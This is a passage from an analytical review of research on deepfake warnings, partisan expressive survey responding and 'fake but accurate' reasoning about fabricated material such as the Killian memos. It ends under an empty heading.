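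John Carter is also fictional, so the question of whether he is guilty can only be about a story, and in the story a man admits to taking a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that people readily judge film characters guilty of crimes while knowing the film is made up. In their view, this makes fictional scenarios a reasonable way to study real judgements. But it could equally mean that participants were answering a question about a plot, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they'd treat a real official after seeing a fake video of him.

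The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem. Participants had to keep track of a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, and some of the effect may reflect "inattention to the epistemic structure of the task". The researchers found no sign of such confusion in the written explanations. Still, the published abstract includes the caveat that task framing could account for the video's influence, which the abstract of the preprint, *Seeing is Believing*, omits.

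### A larger test with a fake witness

Group size is no longer a concern in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, or about 250 per group. Clark and Lewandowsky are co-authors, so this is not an independent check, but the scenario was new. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash that left a woman with fractured ribs and a head injury. The briefing included a comment on road safety from a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most participants then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw Whittaker driving the car. The control group read only the briefing.

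In both experiments, warned viewers gave lower guilt ratings than unwarned viewers but higher ratings than the control group. The warning had a much larger effect on how fake people thought the video was than on guilt ratings. In the first experiment, it explained about 27% of the variation in the former and about 13% in the latter. In the second, the figures were 18% and 6%.

In Experiment 1, the woman in the video spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and gave higher guilt ratings after it, perhaps because they could hear the flaws in an AI voice more easily when the accent was familiar. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to make a warning work better by giving people another reason to distrust the woman, because earlier research suggested that British listeners would trust that accent less.

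Experiment 2 was less subtle, with a voiceover introducing the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings but didn't make the warning more effective. Based on calculations from the published test statistics, the warning removed roughly a third of the accusation's effect when she was introduced as a doctor and roughly a fifth when she was introduced as a fraudster. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect.

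One likely reason is that the voiceover was part of the video participants had just been warned was fake. Warned participants trusted the voiceover less, especially when it praised the witness. So in the doctor's case, the warning undermined both the accusation and the credentials that made it believable.

The same statistics suggest that many warned viewers thought the woman might really have made the accusation. If the video is a deepfake, she never accused anybody, so it shouldn't matter whether she is a doctor or a fraudster. Yet her reputation still affected warned viewers' guilt ratings, by about half as much as it affected unwarned viewers'.

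The warning said that someone had flagged the video and that its content was "likely to be false", which left participants some room to think it might be true. The study is therefore strong evidence that a realistic warning leaves much of a video's influence in place, but weaker evidence that the influence survives in people who are certain the video is fake.

### Low credibility and damaged reputations

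Studies of real politicians get around the problem of fictional characters, though they bring another, because most of them measure whether viewers find a video credible instead of telling them that it is fake. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The authentic version had a real interview clip in which she stresses the importance of Christian values in Europe. The other three all carried a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

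- The decontextualised version kept the real clip and changed only the caption.
- The cheapfake, made with ordinary editing, added audio from other interviews.
- The deepfake used a voice imitator and an app that altered von der Leyen's lips, so that she appeared to state the preference herself.

Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate the post's credibility, von der Leyen's integrity, and the false claim that she supports giving preference to Christian refugees.

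| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Integrity of von der Leyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Decontextualised | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | about 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its confidence intervals all imply 2.73, so two digits have probably been swapped.)

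Viewers rated the deepfake the least credible version, yet those who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the authentic clip, and thought less of von der Leyen. The cheapfake also increased belief in the claim, but its effect on her integrity rating was not significant. Weikmann and colleagues found that credibility ratings could not account for the false belief, which they take as tentative evidence that credibility judgements and false beliefs arise separately.

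These effects are modest. The deepfake moved people from leaning slightly against the claim to almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is a reasonable position after watching a dubious video about a politician they know little about. Nobody had warned them, and a rating of 2.73 out of 7 is far from certainty that the video was fake.

People can also distrust a video for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, collected written responses from 601 people who had watched political deepfakes. When the fake message was plausible, most of those who distrusted it said they did so because the politician was insincere. Such viewers would give the video a low credibility rating *because* they thought badly of the politician, which would explain why low credibility and a damaged reputation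 occur together.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), published in *Communication Research*, comes closer to testing known fakes, because some participants read a fact-check. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times over about a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In the deepfakes, Nancy Pelosi sympathises with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma delivers an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

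Viewers found both fake videos far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. A point-by-point fact-check shown straight after the video made it even less believable but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, shown before the video, had almost no effect.

The damage was greatest among the politician's existing supporters, partly because opponents' ratings were already low, and it had mostly faded by the end of the week. It was also confined to the person in the video. Americans who heard the fake Pelosi defend the rioters thought less of her but became no more sympathetic to the riot.

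However, Weikmann and colleagues cite research on a fictitious politician in which journalists' fact-checks did reduce the damage from fake videos. A correction's effect may depend on what it is correcting, since it is easier to clear someone of a specific scandal than to remove the unpleasant feeling of having watched them say something vile.

### What keeps the influence going?

Remaining doubt about whether the video is fake probably explains much of the effect on guilt ratings. It fits the second and third confession experiments, and it explains why a fake witness's reputation still mattered to people who had read a warning. It explains the Pelosi study less well, because a fact-check there made the video less believable but didn't reduce the reputational damage. Psychologists have several explanations for why a video can still influence people who don't believe it, but the evidence for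 them is uneven.

The best-known explanation comes from research on the continued influence effect. When people hear about an event, they build a mental model of what happened and why. A correction can leave a gap in that model, and people would rather fill it with discredited information than leave it empty. Spearing and colleagues suggest that this happened with the hit-and-run, because without the accusation against Whittaker there was no suspect.

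Researchers could test this explanation by telling some participants that the police had caught another driver. If the explanation is right, suspicion of Whittaker should then fall sharply. Neither confession study included such a condition, nor did the hit-and-run study, so the explanation remains a guess. It also fits the bribery video poorly, because Carter's confession was the only reason to think there had been a bribe, and without it there is no event left to explain.

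Spearing and colleagues offer the mental model partly to explain why their result differs from earlier work, in which corrections often wiped out the effect of false information on people's impressions of a person. Their explanation implies that a reputation should recover more easily than a belief about a crime. But a fact-check didn't restore Pelosi's or Buma's reputation, though both recovered over the following days.

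#### Memory

People may remember what they saw and forget where it came from. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words left a memory that overrode viewers' doubts about the video, though they add that their study can't identify the mechanism. There is some evidence that deepfakes can produce false memories, but Gillian Murphy, who led one study of this effect, did not think it showed a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with older kinds of misinformation, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*.

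Forgetting cannot fully explain the results of the confession experiments, because participants answered within minutes of reading the warning and many then agreed that the video was fake. They might still not have thought of the warning when they judged guilt, since that question came before the one about deepfakes. Reversing the order of the questions would be an easy way to test this.

Memory theories predict that a message's influence will grow over time if people remember the message but forget that it was unreliable. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. In the Pelosi study, the influence shrank over a week. However, a week is short, and the study tracked feelings about politicians more closely than memories of what they had said.

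Repetition might make a fake claim feel familiar and therefore true. Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025), a page sponsored by the university behind the research, describes a study of 8,070 people in several countries. Those who had already come across a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim that she manipulates people online for money. But people who come across such videos may already be more inclined to believe them. The Pelosi experiment avoided that problem by controlling who saw the video twice. A second viewing further harmed Pelosi's reputation among Americans but did not make the video more believable.

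#### Emotional association

That last result suggests that a fake can change how people feel about someone without changing what they believe. Viewers who watch a person say something repellent associate that person with it, and a later correction addresses only the facts. This would explain why the Pelosi deepfake lowered opinions of Pelosi but did not change opinions of the riot, and why its effect wore off, as a passing feeling would.

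Across seven studies in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues had 2,558 people watch or listen to a stranger called Chris describing himself in very positive or very negative terms, in either genuine or deepfaked recordings. Participants then rated him and took an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate someone with good or bad. Deepfakes shifted the reaction-time measure by 1.37 standard deviations among people who correctly identified them as fake. Among everyone who saw or heard a deepfake, the shift was between 1.16 and 1.41, depending on how the researchers had made the recording.

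This is a very large effect, but the people who identified the deepfakes hadn't been warned beforehand. Some may have decided that the recording was fake only when the researchers raised the possibility. By then they had already formed a view of Chris, and they knew nothing else about him. Hughes and colleagues therefore show that spotting a fake doesn't undo a first impression, but they don't show that an impression can form when people know from the start that they're watching a fake.

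Emotional association also doesn't easily explain the responses to the bribery video. In Experiment 1, 28 of the 52 viewers who thought it was a deepfake said Carter was guilty and cited its content as their reason. If they had merely picked up a bad feeling about him, we might expect them to say that he seemed shifty. In one response that Clark and Lewandowsky quote to illustrate their coding, a participant treated the confession as evidence: "He admitted that he took the money".

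#### Plausibility

A fake can also suggest something that viewers judge likely for other reasons. A person might accept that a video of an official confessing to bribery is a forgery and still think that officials take bribes. Weikmann and colleagues built their false claim around a real controversy, the reported discrimination against people of colour fleeing Ukraine, and von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat. Some participants may have disbelieved the video but still found the claim plausible.

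Plausibility does not seem necessary for a deepfake to damage a reputation, though it may well help a false claim survive a warning. The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes were wildly out of character, yet they did the most harm among supporters, who had the least reason to think that their politician held such views. In another experiment, with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, viewers found implausible deepfakes of a Democratic politician less credible than a plausible one, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more.

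Researchers could separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of watching the video by telling some participants, in one sentence, that a fake confession exists, without showing it to them. If those participants suspected Carter as much as people who had watched the video, raising the idea would be enough to explain the suspicion. If they suspected him less, seeing the confession would matter even to viewers who know it is fake.

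## Do people who endorse false claims really know they are false?

In the deepfake experiments, people indicated on a scale that they accepted a video was fake, and the researchers had to take their word for it. Political polls have the same problem. When half of a party's supporters tell a pollster that they agree with a debunked claim, some may believe it, some may be guessing in their party's favour, and others may know it is false but say yes to show whose side they are on. A poll that counts all the yeses together can't show whether anybody is knowingly endorsing a falsehood. The difference also matters for labels, which give new information to people who are guessing but not to those who already know the claim is false.

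Political scientists use the term "expressive responding" for survey answers that people give to support their side but don't believe. Malka and Adelman stress in *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review for the journal *Perspectives on Politics*, that an answer counts only if it is insincere. A Republican who believes a claim partly because it flatters Republicans has a partisan motive but is still reporting a real belief.

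*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses the term "allegiance affirmation" for asserting something out of loyalty without treating it as true in one's own reasoning. One of its examples is the American conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist. They didn't panic, and they generally didn't reason as if this were true.

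People also give silly answers for fun. *Too humble for words* suggests that Republicans may troll psychologists when they think a survey is meant to make their side look irrational. How often this happens seems to depend on the respondents and the topic. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged 2.5% of its participants as mischievous, whereas earlier work on conspiracy beliefs had reported 21% and 22%.

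### How researchers try to catch insincere answers

The most popular way to test this is to pay people for correct answers, so that exaggerating for their party costs them money. Malka and Adelman describe two early studies by Bullock and colleagues that made this approach influential. In the first, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions was 11.8% of the scale without payment and 5.3% when a correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, payment cut the gap from 14.5% to 5.8%, and paying for "don't know" as well cut it to 2.8%.

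Payment may narrow the gap for reasons other than stopping people from lying. It might make them think harder, look up the answer or guess what the researchers want to hear. Paying for "don't know" also removes honest guesses from the data, because the researchers counted each "don't know" as neutral. According to Malka and Adelman, payment did not make the answers in Bullock's studies more accurate, which is odd if people knew the truth and were hiding it.

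Paying people for correct answers also can't reveal knowledge they don't have. Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Motivation Gap*, taught Americans how to trace a picture with a reverse image search, then showed them real photographs with accurate or misleading captions. Paying for correct answers did not significantly improve their judgement at the time. Paying them to run the search did, though only modestly, so most of the wrong answers presumably came from ignorance.

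A cheaper method is to ask people to be honest. This gives them no reason to guess what the researchers think, but anyone willing to mislead a pollster can ignore the request.

A list experiment hides each person's answer. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used one in July 2021 to study the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. One group saw four statements, including "I voted in the election", and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group did the same with those four statements plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud". In the published responses, the average count was 1.173 for the short list and 1.455 for the long one. The difference of 0.282 means that about 28% of participants agreed with the extra statement, though nobody can tell which participants did. Hiding answers should make people who fear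 disapproval more willing to answer truthfully, but it doesn't stop people from endorsing a false claim because they enjoy backing their side, even in private. The method also needs very large samples.

People sometimes use a survey question to express an opinion it didn't ask about. For example, a diner who is furious about slow service may give the food a low rating if the form asks only about the food. Researchers can test for this by asking about the service first, as long as they have guessed correctly what people want to complain about.

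Paying people for correct answers is a poor test of whether they believe a claim like "the 2020 election was stolen", because believers can guess that the researchers disagree and will pay for the opposite answer. Graham and Yair therefore let people bet on events whose outcome everyone would soon see, such as whether Donald Trump would still be president in late January 2021. This method works only when a false claim comes with a prediction, and it tests belief in the prediction more directly than belief in the claim.

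The cleanest way to test whether people know a claim is false is to ask them a question whose answer they can see. A wrong answer must then come from loyalty, mischief or carelessness. Few political falsehoods allow such a test, but a dispute about the size of a crowd did.

### The inauguration photographs

On the first full day of Trump's presidency in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed that Obama's crowd in 2009 had been far bigger. For *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days, showing them one photograph from each inauguration. Half had to say which photograph had more people in it, a question that nobody answering honestly should get wrong. The other half had to say which inauguration each photograph came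 from. The researchers published the shares of wrong answers that week in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017).

| Group | Wrong about which photo had more people | Wrong about which inauguration was which |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 15% | 41% |
| Clinton voters | 2% | 8% |
| Nonvoters | 3% | 21% |

Much of the 41% among Trump voters in the right-hand column could be honest error or a hopeful guess, since a fifth of nonvoters, who had less reason to favour either president, also matched the photographs to the wrong inaugurations. Such mistakes can explain very little of the Trump voters' figure in the middle column. If about 3% of people slip up or answer carelessly, roughly 12 in every 100 Trump voters chose the visibly emptier picture for some other reason, and loyalty is the obvious one.

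The true share of Trump voters willing to give a wrong answer to support him may have been higher, because the photographs had no labels in this version of the question and some voters may not have recognised his crowd. But the great majority of Trump voters gave the right answer, two days after the White House had told them otherwise.

Schaffner and Luks did not preregister their study, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance. The conference poster *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* gives this as a reason for repeating the study. Ross and Levy's preregistered replication, *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (2023), found the same pattern with a smaller effect. They collected their data from 1,018 people in October 2019, according to *Expressive responding*, an article by Dolan (2024) for the news site PsyPost. The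 argument about crowd sizes was more than two years old by then, so you'd expect a weaker effect if people had been using the question to take sides in a live dispute.

Strong Republicans in the replication were more likely to pick the wrong photograph than people who leaned Republican. Those who picked it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist. This fits the idea that both answers were displays of loyalty, but people who give outrageous answers for fun would also choose both.

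### The stolen election

Graham and Yair looked for the same kind of insincerity in a claim with much higher stakes. They ran four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table shows their results for Republicans. The first four rows give average belief that Biden won only because of fraud, on a scale from 0 ("definitely would have won either way") to 100 ("definitely due to voter fraud"). The other rows give the percentage who agreed with each claim or made each prediction.

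| Method | Ordinary answer | Answer with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Request to be honest | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Request plus a hint that researchers notice false answers | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| First asking how much fraud there was | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| First asking whether electing Biden was the right decision | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| List experiment | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Bet that Trump would still be president (November 2020) | 26.6% | 20.9% |
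| Bet on Trump's return by the end of August 2021, separate groups | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| Same bet, same people asked twice | 14.9% | 13.8% |

Only the November bet produced a statistically significant drop. That drop suggests that about a fifth of the Republicans who predicted that Trump would hold on to power didn't think this was the most likely outcome. Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who directly endorsed the fraud claim appeared to believe it.

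The evidence is good, but it doesn't support a claim as precise as "nearly everyone." The list experiment has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so insincere answers could account for as many as 12 of the 55 points. Asking people to answer honestly gave much more precise estimates, but a determined loyalist could ignore the request.

The bets had low stakes. Participants chose a ticket for a $100 draw in the first study and a $500 draw in the second. If each draw had a single winner, a ticket was worth about ten cents on average, and some people would give up ten cents to back their candidate. The bets also tested only some of the people who endorsed the fraud claim. Someone can believe that an election was stolen and still doubt that anyone will reverse it. In July 2021, 55% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only through fraud, but fewer than 15% predicted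 that Trump would be back in office by the end of August.

Careless answers make the July result even harder to interpret. Among Democrats, 7.6% also predicted Trump's return, and 8.3% did so when money was at stake. Some of them must have clicked without reading, and presumably some Republicans did too.

Other work on the claim doesn't clearly suggest that people are insincere either. In *The Big Lie*, Fahey (2022) ran another set of experiments that encouraged people to answer accurately. One treatment, which let people express a related opinion, had a significant effect in the opposite direction from expected.

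#### Believing without being convinced

People who sincerely endorse a false claim can still be unsure of it. Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim divided about evenly between "probably" and "definitely". To test how much weight those words deserved, Graham and Yair asked the same people again within about two weeks. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "not sure", those who had first said "definitely" averaged 0.91 the second time, while those who had said "probably" averaged 0.63, not far above the midpoint.

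This is unusually steady for a political falsehood. Trump had also claimed that people cast millions of illegal votes in 2016. Republicans who endorsed that claim with complete confidence averaged only 0.64 when researchers asked them again.

Giving the same answer twice is good evidence that people weren't guessing. It is weaker evidence that they believed the claim, because committed partisans who only wanted to show support for their party would also say "definitely" both times. The case for sincerity therefore depends on the other methods, which have small stakes and wide margins of error. I would still take "probably" at face value for most people, since someone who only wanted to show support would have little reason to choose the less certain answer.

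The findings on the crowd photographs and the stolen election seem to conflict because the wrong answer was easier to believe about the election. People can't check a ballot count by looking at it, and Republicans who trusted Trump had heard him insist on fraud for months, so they could give the loyal answer, that the election was stolen, without lying. Trump voters who looked at the two photographs could give the loyal answer only by lying, and most of them answered honestly.

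### How common are insincere answers?

Malka and Adelman found 12 relevant articles and judged the evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive topics to be limited and ambiguous. Much of it came from questions that few people argue about, such as the exact size of a rise in temperature. Paying people for correct answers had less effect on more divisive topics. When Peterson and Iyengar did this with questions on which the parties differed by as much as 50 percentage points, the gap shrank by about a third. In their later study of beliefs about COVID-19, payment didn't reduce the gap at all. Phone location data also showed that people in Republican-voting counties kept less distance from each other in the spring of 2020, so in that case the survey answers matched what people did.

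In *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (2025), Garrett and colleagues invented falsehoods that nobody could have heard before and presented them to the same Americans in eight waves of surveys during and after the 2020 election season. Some of the falsehoods attacked the participant's own party and others attacked the opposing one. If participants had been answering to support their party rather than to report their beliefs, they should have endorsed far more of the attacks on their opponents, but they endorsed the two kinds at similar rates. The bias towards endorsing attacks on opponents grew modestly as election day approached. However, people may have little reason to show loyalty by endorsing an invented rumour, since no politician has asked them to defend it.

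The most recent direct test concerns the economy. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more cheerful about the economy and Democrats much gloomier. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Graham tested whether they meant it. In April and May 2025, he recruited more than 2,800 Americans and asked them to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government hadn't yet released. He offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction.

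Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the payment and by 0.38 with it. The drop was not statistically significant, and a second way of scoring the predictions showed no change. People who could earn the payment spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but they didn't become less partisan. Graham told Dolan that the gap "appears to be mostly genuine", but acknowledged that one study can't rule out a small effect.

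In *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026), Graham also reanalysed 44 American studies. On average, the methods for reducing insincerity shrank the gap between the parties by about 25%, according to Poliscidata's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. That figure is a share of the gap, not the share of partisans who were lying. It could be too low, because some of the methods are weak, or too high, because payment may correct lazy or biased thinking in people who were already sincere. Graham found no sign that stronger partisans were more prone to expressive responding, so the pattern among strong Republicans in the crowd replication may be specific to that dispute.

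#### Does it matter if they don't mean it?

Some political scientists are reassured by the idea that partisans privately know the facts, since they could then use those facts when they vote. Malka and Adelman think this is wishful thinking. In Bullock and colleagues' work, people's unpaid answers matched their votes more closely than their paid answers did. If payment brings out people's real beliefs, they don't seem to vote on those beliefs. A simpler reading is that votes and unpaid answers both express loyalty.

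An experiment by Robbett and Matthews supports Malka and Adelman. All participants could earn money for correct answers, but some answered alone while others voted as a group, so each voter's answer counted for less. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points when people decided alone and about 13 when they voted. People lose little by siding with their party when their own choice is unlikely to decide the result, as is true for almost every voter and almost everyone who shares a post.

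Someone who privately knows that a claim is false may therefore go on acting as its supporter. (Some voters openly concede that a claim isn't factual and defend it anyway, and they aren't giving insincere answers at all.)

### A test for AI fabrications

Some people endorse political claims they can see are false, and responses to the crowd photographs show this about as clearly as a survey can. Most endorsement of contested claims seems sincere, though people often only half believe the claims. Existing methods distinguish outright lying from belief reasonably well when the answer is obvious, but poorly when people are unsure.

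People are often unsure whether an image is AI-generated. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) describes the comments under a fake photograph of the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, which a Facebook user had posted as evidence that an attack was staged. Most commenters thought it was real and a few said it was AI. Others couldn't decide, including one who wrote "I think the first pic is fake" but added that the other pictures might be real. If that person had shared the post, it would be hard to say whether they knowingly endorsed a fabrication.

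No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether partisans who vouch for AI fabrications are sincere. Qian and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, but they used real photographs and were not testing partisan loyalty. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, deliberately left out posts that clearly leaned left or right. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* did use partisan images, and its 1,800 participants often dismissed authentic photographs as AI-made when the pictures conflicted with their politics. They may have believed this or been refusing to concede a point to the other side.

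Researchers could settle whether an image is a photograph more easily than whether there was election fraud, because they can make the image themselves. If they generated it while the participant watched, its origin would be as obvious as the size of a crowd, and a participant who still called it a photograph would almost certainly be insincere.

For images that people haven't watched being made, the researchers could pay for honest probabilities. Suppose a participant states the chance that an image is AI-made and earns $1 minus the square of the error, where the truth counts as 1 for an AI image and 0 for a photograph. People maximise their expected earnings by stating what they really think. Someone who thinks there is a chance *q* that the image is AI-made but insists that it is certainly a photograph earns *q*² dollars less, on average, than they would by answering honestly.

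| Private belief that the image is AI-made | Expected cost of insisting it is a photograph |
|---|---|
| 20% | $0.04 |
| 40% | $0.16 |
| 70% | $0.49 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

The payment puts the most pressure on people who know the image is fake, the group the test is meant to identify. It would do much less to stop people who half believe the image from exaggerating, so the researchers would have to vary the amount and check whether the answers changed.

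The test would also need separate questions about the image's origin and the event it shows, images that help each party, and a group that sees no images. Participants should explain their answers in their own words, as they did for Clark and Lewandowsky, and have a real chance to post the image, with or without a note saying that AI made it. Someone who bets that the image is AI-made and then posts it as a photograph is knowingly endorsing a fabrication. Half of the participants should decide whether to post before they hear about the bet, because being paid to think about accuracy might discourage them from posting.

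## Why do people defend fabrications as true in a deeper sense?

Some people admit that an item is fabricated but defend it because they think it represents something real. Amy Kremer came close to this when she called the puppy picture "emblematic". Americans have called this defence "fake but accurate" since a 2004 row over some typed memos.

### The Killian memos

On 8 September 2004, less than two months before a presidential election, the CBS presenter Dan Rather showed viewers four memos about George W. Bush's service as a pilot in the Texas Air National Guard. Their supposed author was Jerry Killian, Bush's squadron commander, who had died in 1984. According to the memos, Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination, and senior officers were pressing Killian to "sugar coat" Bush's record. Bloggers soon pointed out that the type looked like a modern word processor's, and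 several typewriter experts concluded that the memos were forgeries.

Slover, a reporter at the Dallas Morning News, then found Marian Carr Knox, Killian's former secretary, who would have typed the memos. In *Ex-aide disavows Guard memos*, Knox lists the signs of forgery. The typeface matched neither of her typewriters, some of the terms came from the Army, and the signature was on the wrong side of the page. But she also said that "the information in here was correct" and that somebody had picked it up from real memos. A CBS spokeswoman replied that Knox had confirmed the content, which had been the main point of the story. The New York Times headline about Knox included the phrase "fake but accurate", and CBS's critics were furious.

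In *Trees everywhere, forest nowhere in sight*, a piece for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, Wildau, Cluchey and Jeung (2004) complained that television was obsessed with the forgery. They pointed to three witnesses who doubted the memos were authentic but still vouched for their content. They thought it was far more relevant whether Bush had shirked his duties than who had typed the documents.

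Spelled out, the reasoning behind "fake but accurate" goes like this:

1. The item is fabricated.
2. It represents something real.
3. It is acceptable to spread a fabricated item if it represents something real.
4. So it is acceptable to spread this one.

Many people accept the first two steps but reject the third. Wildau and colleagues wanted more coverage of Bush's service, which doesn't require anyone to keep showing the memos. The Nation's *Rather Ridiculous*, a commentary from the left, called the memos "forged but accurate" but still angrily criticized CBS. It argued that two Texas journalists, Molly Ivins and Lou Dubose, had already reported the story properly in a book, and the forgery had now drawn attention away from their work.

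The second step was also shakier than it sounded, because the memos contained several claims and the evidence for them varied.

| Claim in the memos | Evidence apart from the memos |
|---|---|
| Bush missed his medical and lost his flying status | Military records that the White House had already released |
| Killian was unhappy about this | Knox's memory, and at first that of Killian's superior, Bobby Hodges |
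| Killian ordered Bush to take the medical | Knox said no memo about disobedience had existed, and Hodges said he knew of no such order |
| Colonel Walter Staudt was pressing for a better report | Knox thought it in character, but Staudt had retired 18 months before the date on the memo |

Some of the claims were well supported without the memos, but those that depended on them had little other evidence. Knox was a sincere witness to Killian's opinions, but she told CBS that she had no first-hand knowledge of Bush's service, and she told Slover that she considered Bush "unfit for office". CBS stopped defending the documents on 20 September because it couldn't prove they were authentic. An outside panel later concluded that the network had failed to follow basic journalistic standards (PBS, 2005).

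### Gist and verbatim truth

Psychologists describe what Knox was doing more precisely. In a review article, *It's not literally true, but you get the gist*, Langdon, Helgason and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the truth of a statement's literal details (verbatim) and the truth of its general meaning (gist). They argue that people tolerate misinformation, and sometimes spread it on purpose, partly because they believe the gist. Someone can know that a claim is literally false and still think it morally acceptable to share because it is true "in spirit".

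*It Might Become True* (Helgason and Effron, 2022) gives the example of a claim that eating yogurt cuts the risk of catching a cold by 30%. The figure and the illness are verbatim details, and the gist is that yogurt is healthy. Another example is Donald Trump's 2015 statement that the US trade deficit with China was $500 billion. The estimate at the time was $336 billion, so he overstated the deficit by almost half, but a listener could still agree that it was large.

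People also use gist to condemn statements that are literally true. Bill Clinton said "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky, which was correct in the present tense but misled people about the past. Most people would call that dishonest, and they'd be right. Understanding what someone is telling you involves caring about the general meaning, so doing that can't be a mistake in itself.

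#### Imagining that a falsehood could be true

In most of the experiments behind this account, people judge how wrong it is to tell a particular lie. In a set published in 2018, Daniel Effron had people imagine how a falsehood could have been true. Trump supporters, for example, thought it less unethical to tell the falsehood about the size of his inauguration crowd after considering that the crowd would have been bigger in nicer weather. The average effect across several studies of this kind was small, at about 0.18 standard deviations.

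In six studies with 3,607 people, Helgason and Effron tested whether people judge a false claim less harshly when they consider how it might become true in the future. In the first study, 276 people in a British city read facts that contradicted eight advertising claims, such as the claim that a brand of baby formula prevents allergies. Half of them also read a prediction about how each claim might come true, for instance if the company developed the formula further. Everyone then rated how unethical it would be to make each claim now, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 70.5 among people who read the predictions and 74.7 among those who didn't. Participants correctly sorted fact from falsehood 88% of the time, and the predictions had no detectable effect on their accuracy, so the extra leniency doesn't seem to come from confusion about the facts.

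That first result is fragile because it depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the expected direction. The researchers had preregistered the test, and it gave p = 0.038, but an ordinary two-tailed test would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The second study produced a firmer result. In it, 447 business students from 59 countries judged a friend who claims on his CV to have a skill he lacks. Those who first considered that he might take a course in the subject gave the lie an average of 62.4 out of 100, compared with 67.0 for the others (p = 0.012).

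The business students also rated the gist of the friend's claim. On a scale from −3 to +3, they said how far they agreed that "the larger point is correct" or "it is true in spirit", whether or not the claim was literally true. Thinking about the course raised these ratings by 0.31 points, and each extra point was associated with a condemnation score 8.4 points lower. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6-point reduction in condemnation, a little over half of the total effect.

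This is the main evidence that believing the gist of a falsehood leads people to excuse it, but the researchers randomly assigned only the thought about the course. They couldn't randomly assign belief in the gist. A student who had already decided to forgive the friend might then have agreed that the claim was "true in spirit" to justify the decision. The same doubt applies to Kremer, who may have kept the picture up because she believed in its larger point, or may have found that point when people told her to take the picture down.

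In the later studies, which used political falsehoods, people who imagined that a falsehood might come true judged it less harshly and were more willing to share it on social media. The effect on judgement was stronger when the imagined future suited their politics. Helgason and Effron attribute this partisan difference to how easily people can picture a future they already want or expect. Once people picture it, they think of evidence for it, and the same evidence makes the falsehood's general point seem truer today.

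These studies show that people's judgment of a statement depends on more than whether they know it is false. But the effects are modest. A shift of four or five points out of 100 leaves most people disapproving of the lie, and the studies don't show that believing the gist leads people to accept a falsehood they would otherwise condemn.

Believing a story's larger point can also be hard to separate from believing the story itself. *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread* (2023) points out that people tend to find material more accurate and more plausible when it matches their attitudes. Someone who says a story is "basically true" may mean that its larger point is right, or may half suspect that it happened.

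#### Correcting the gist

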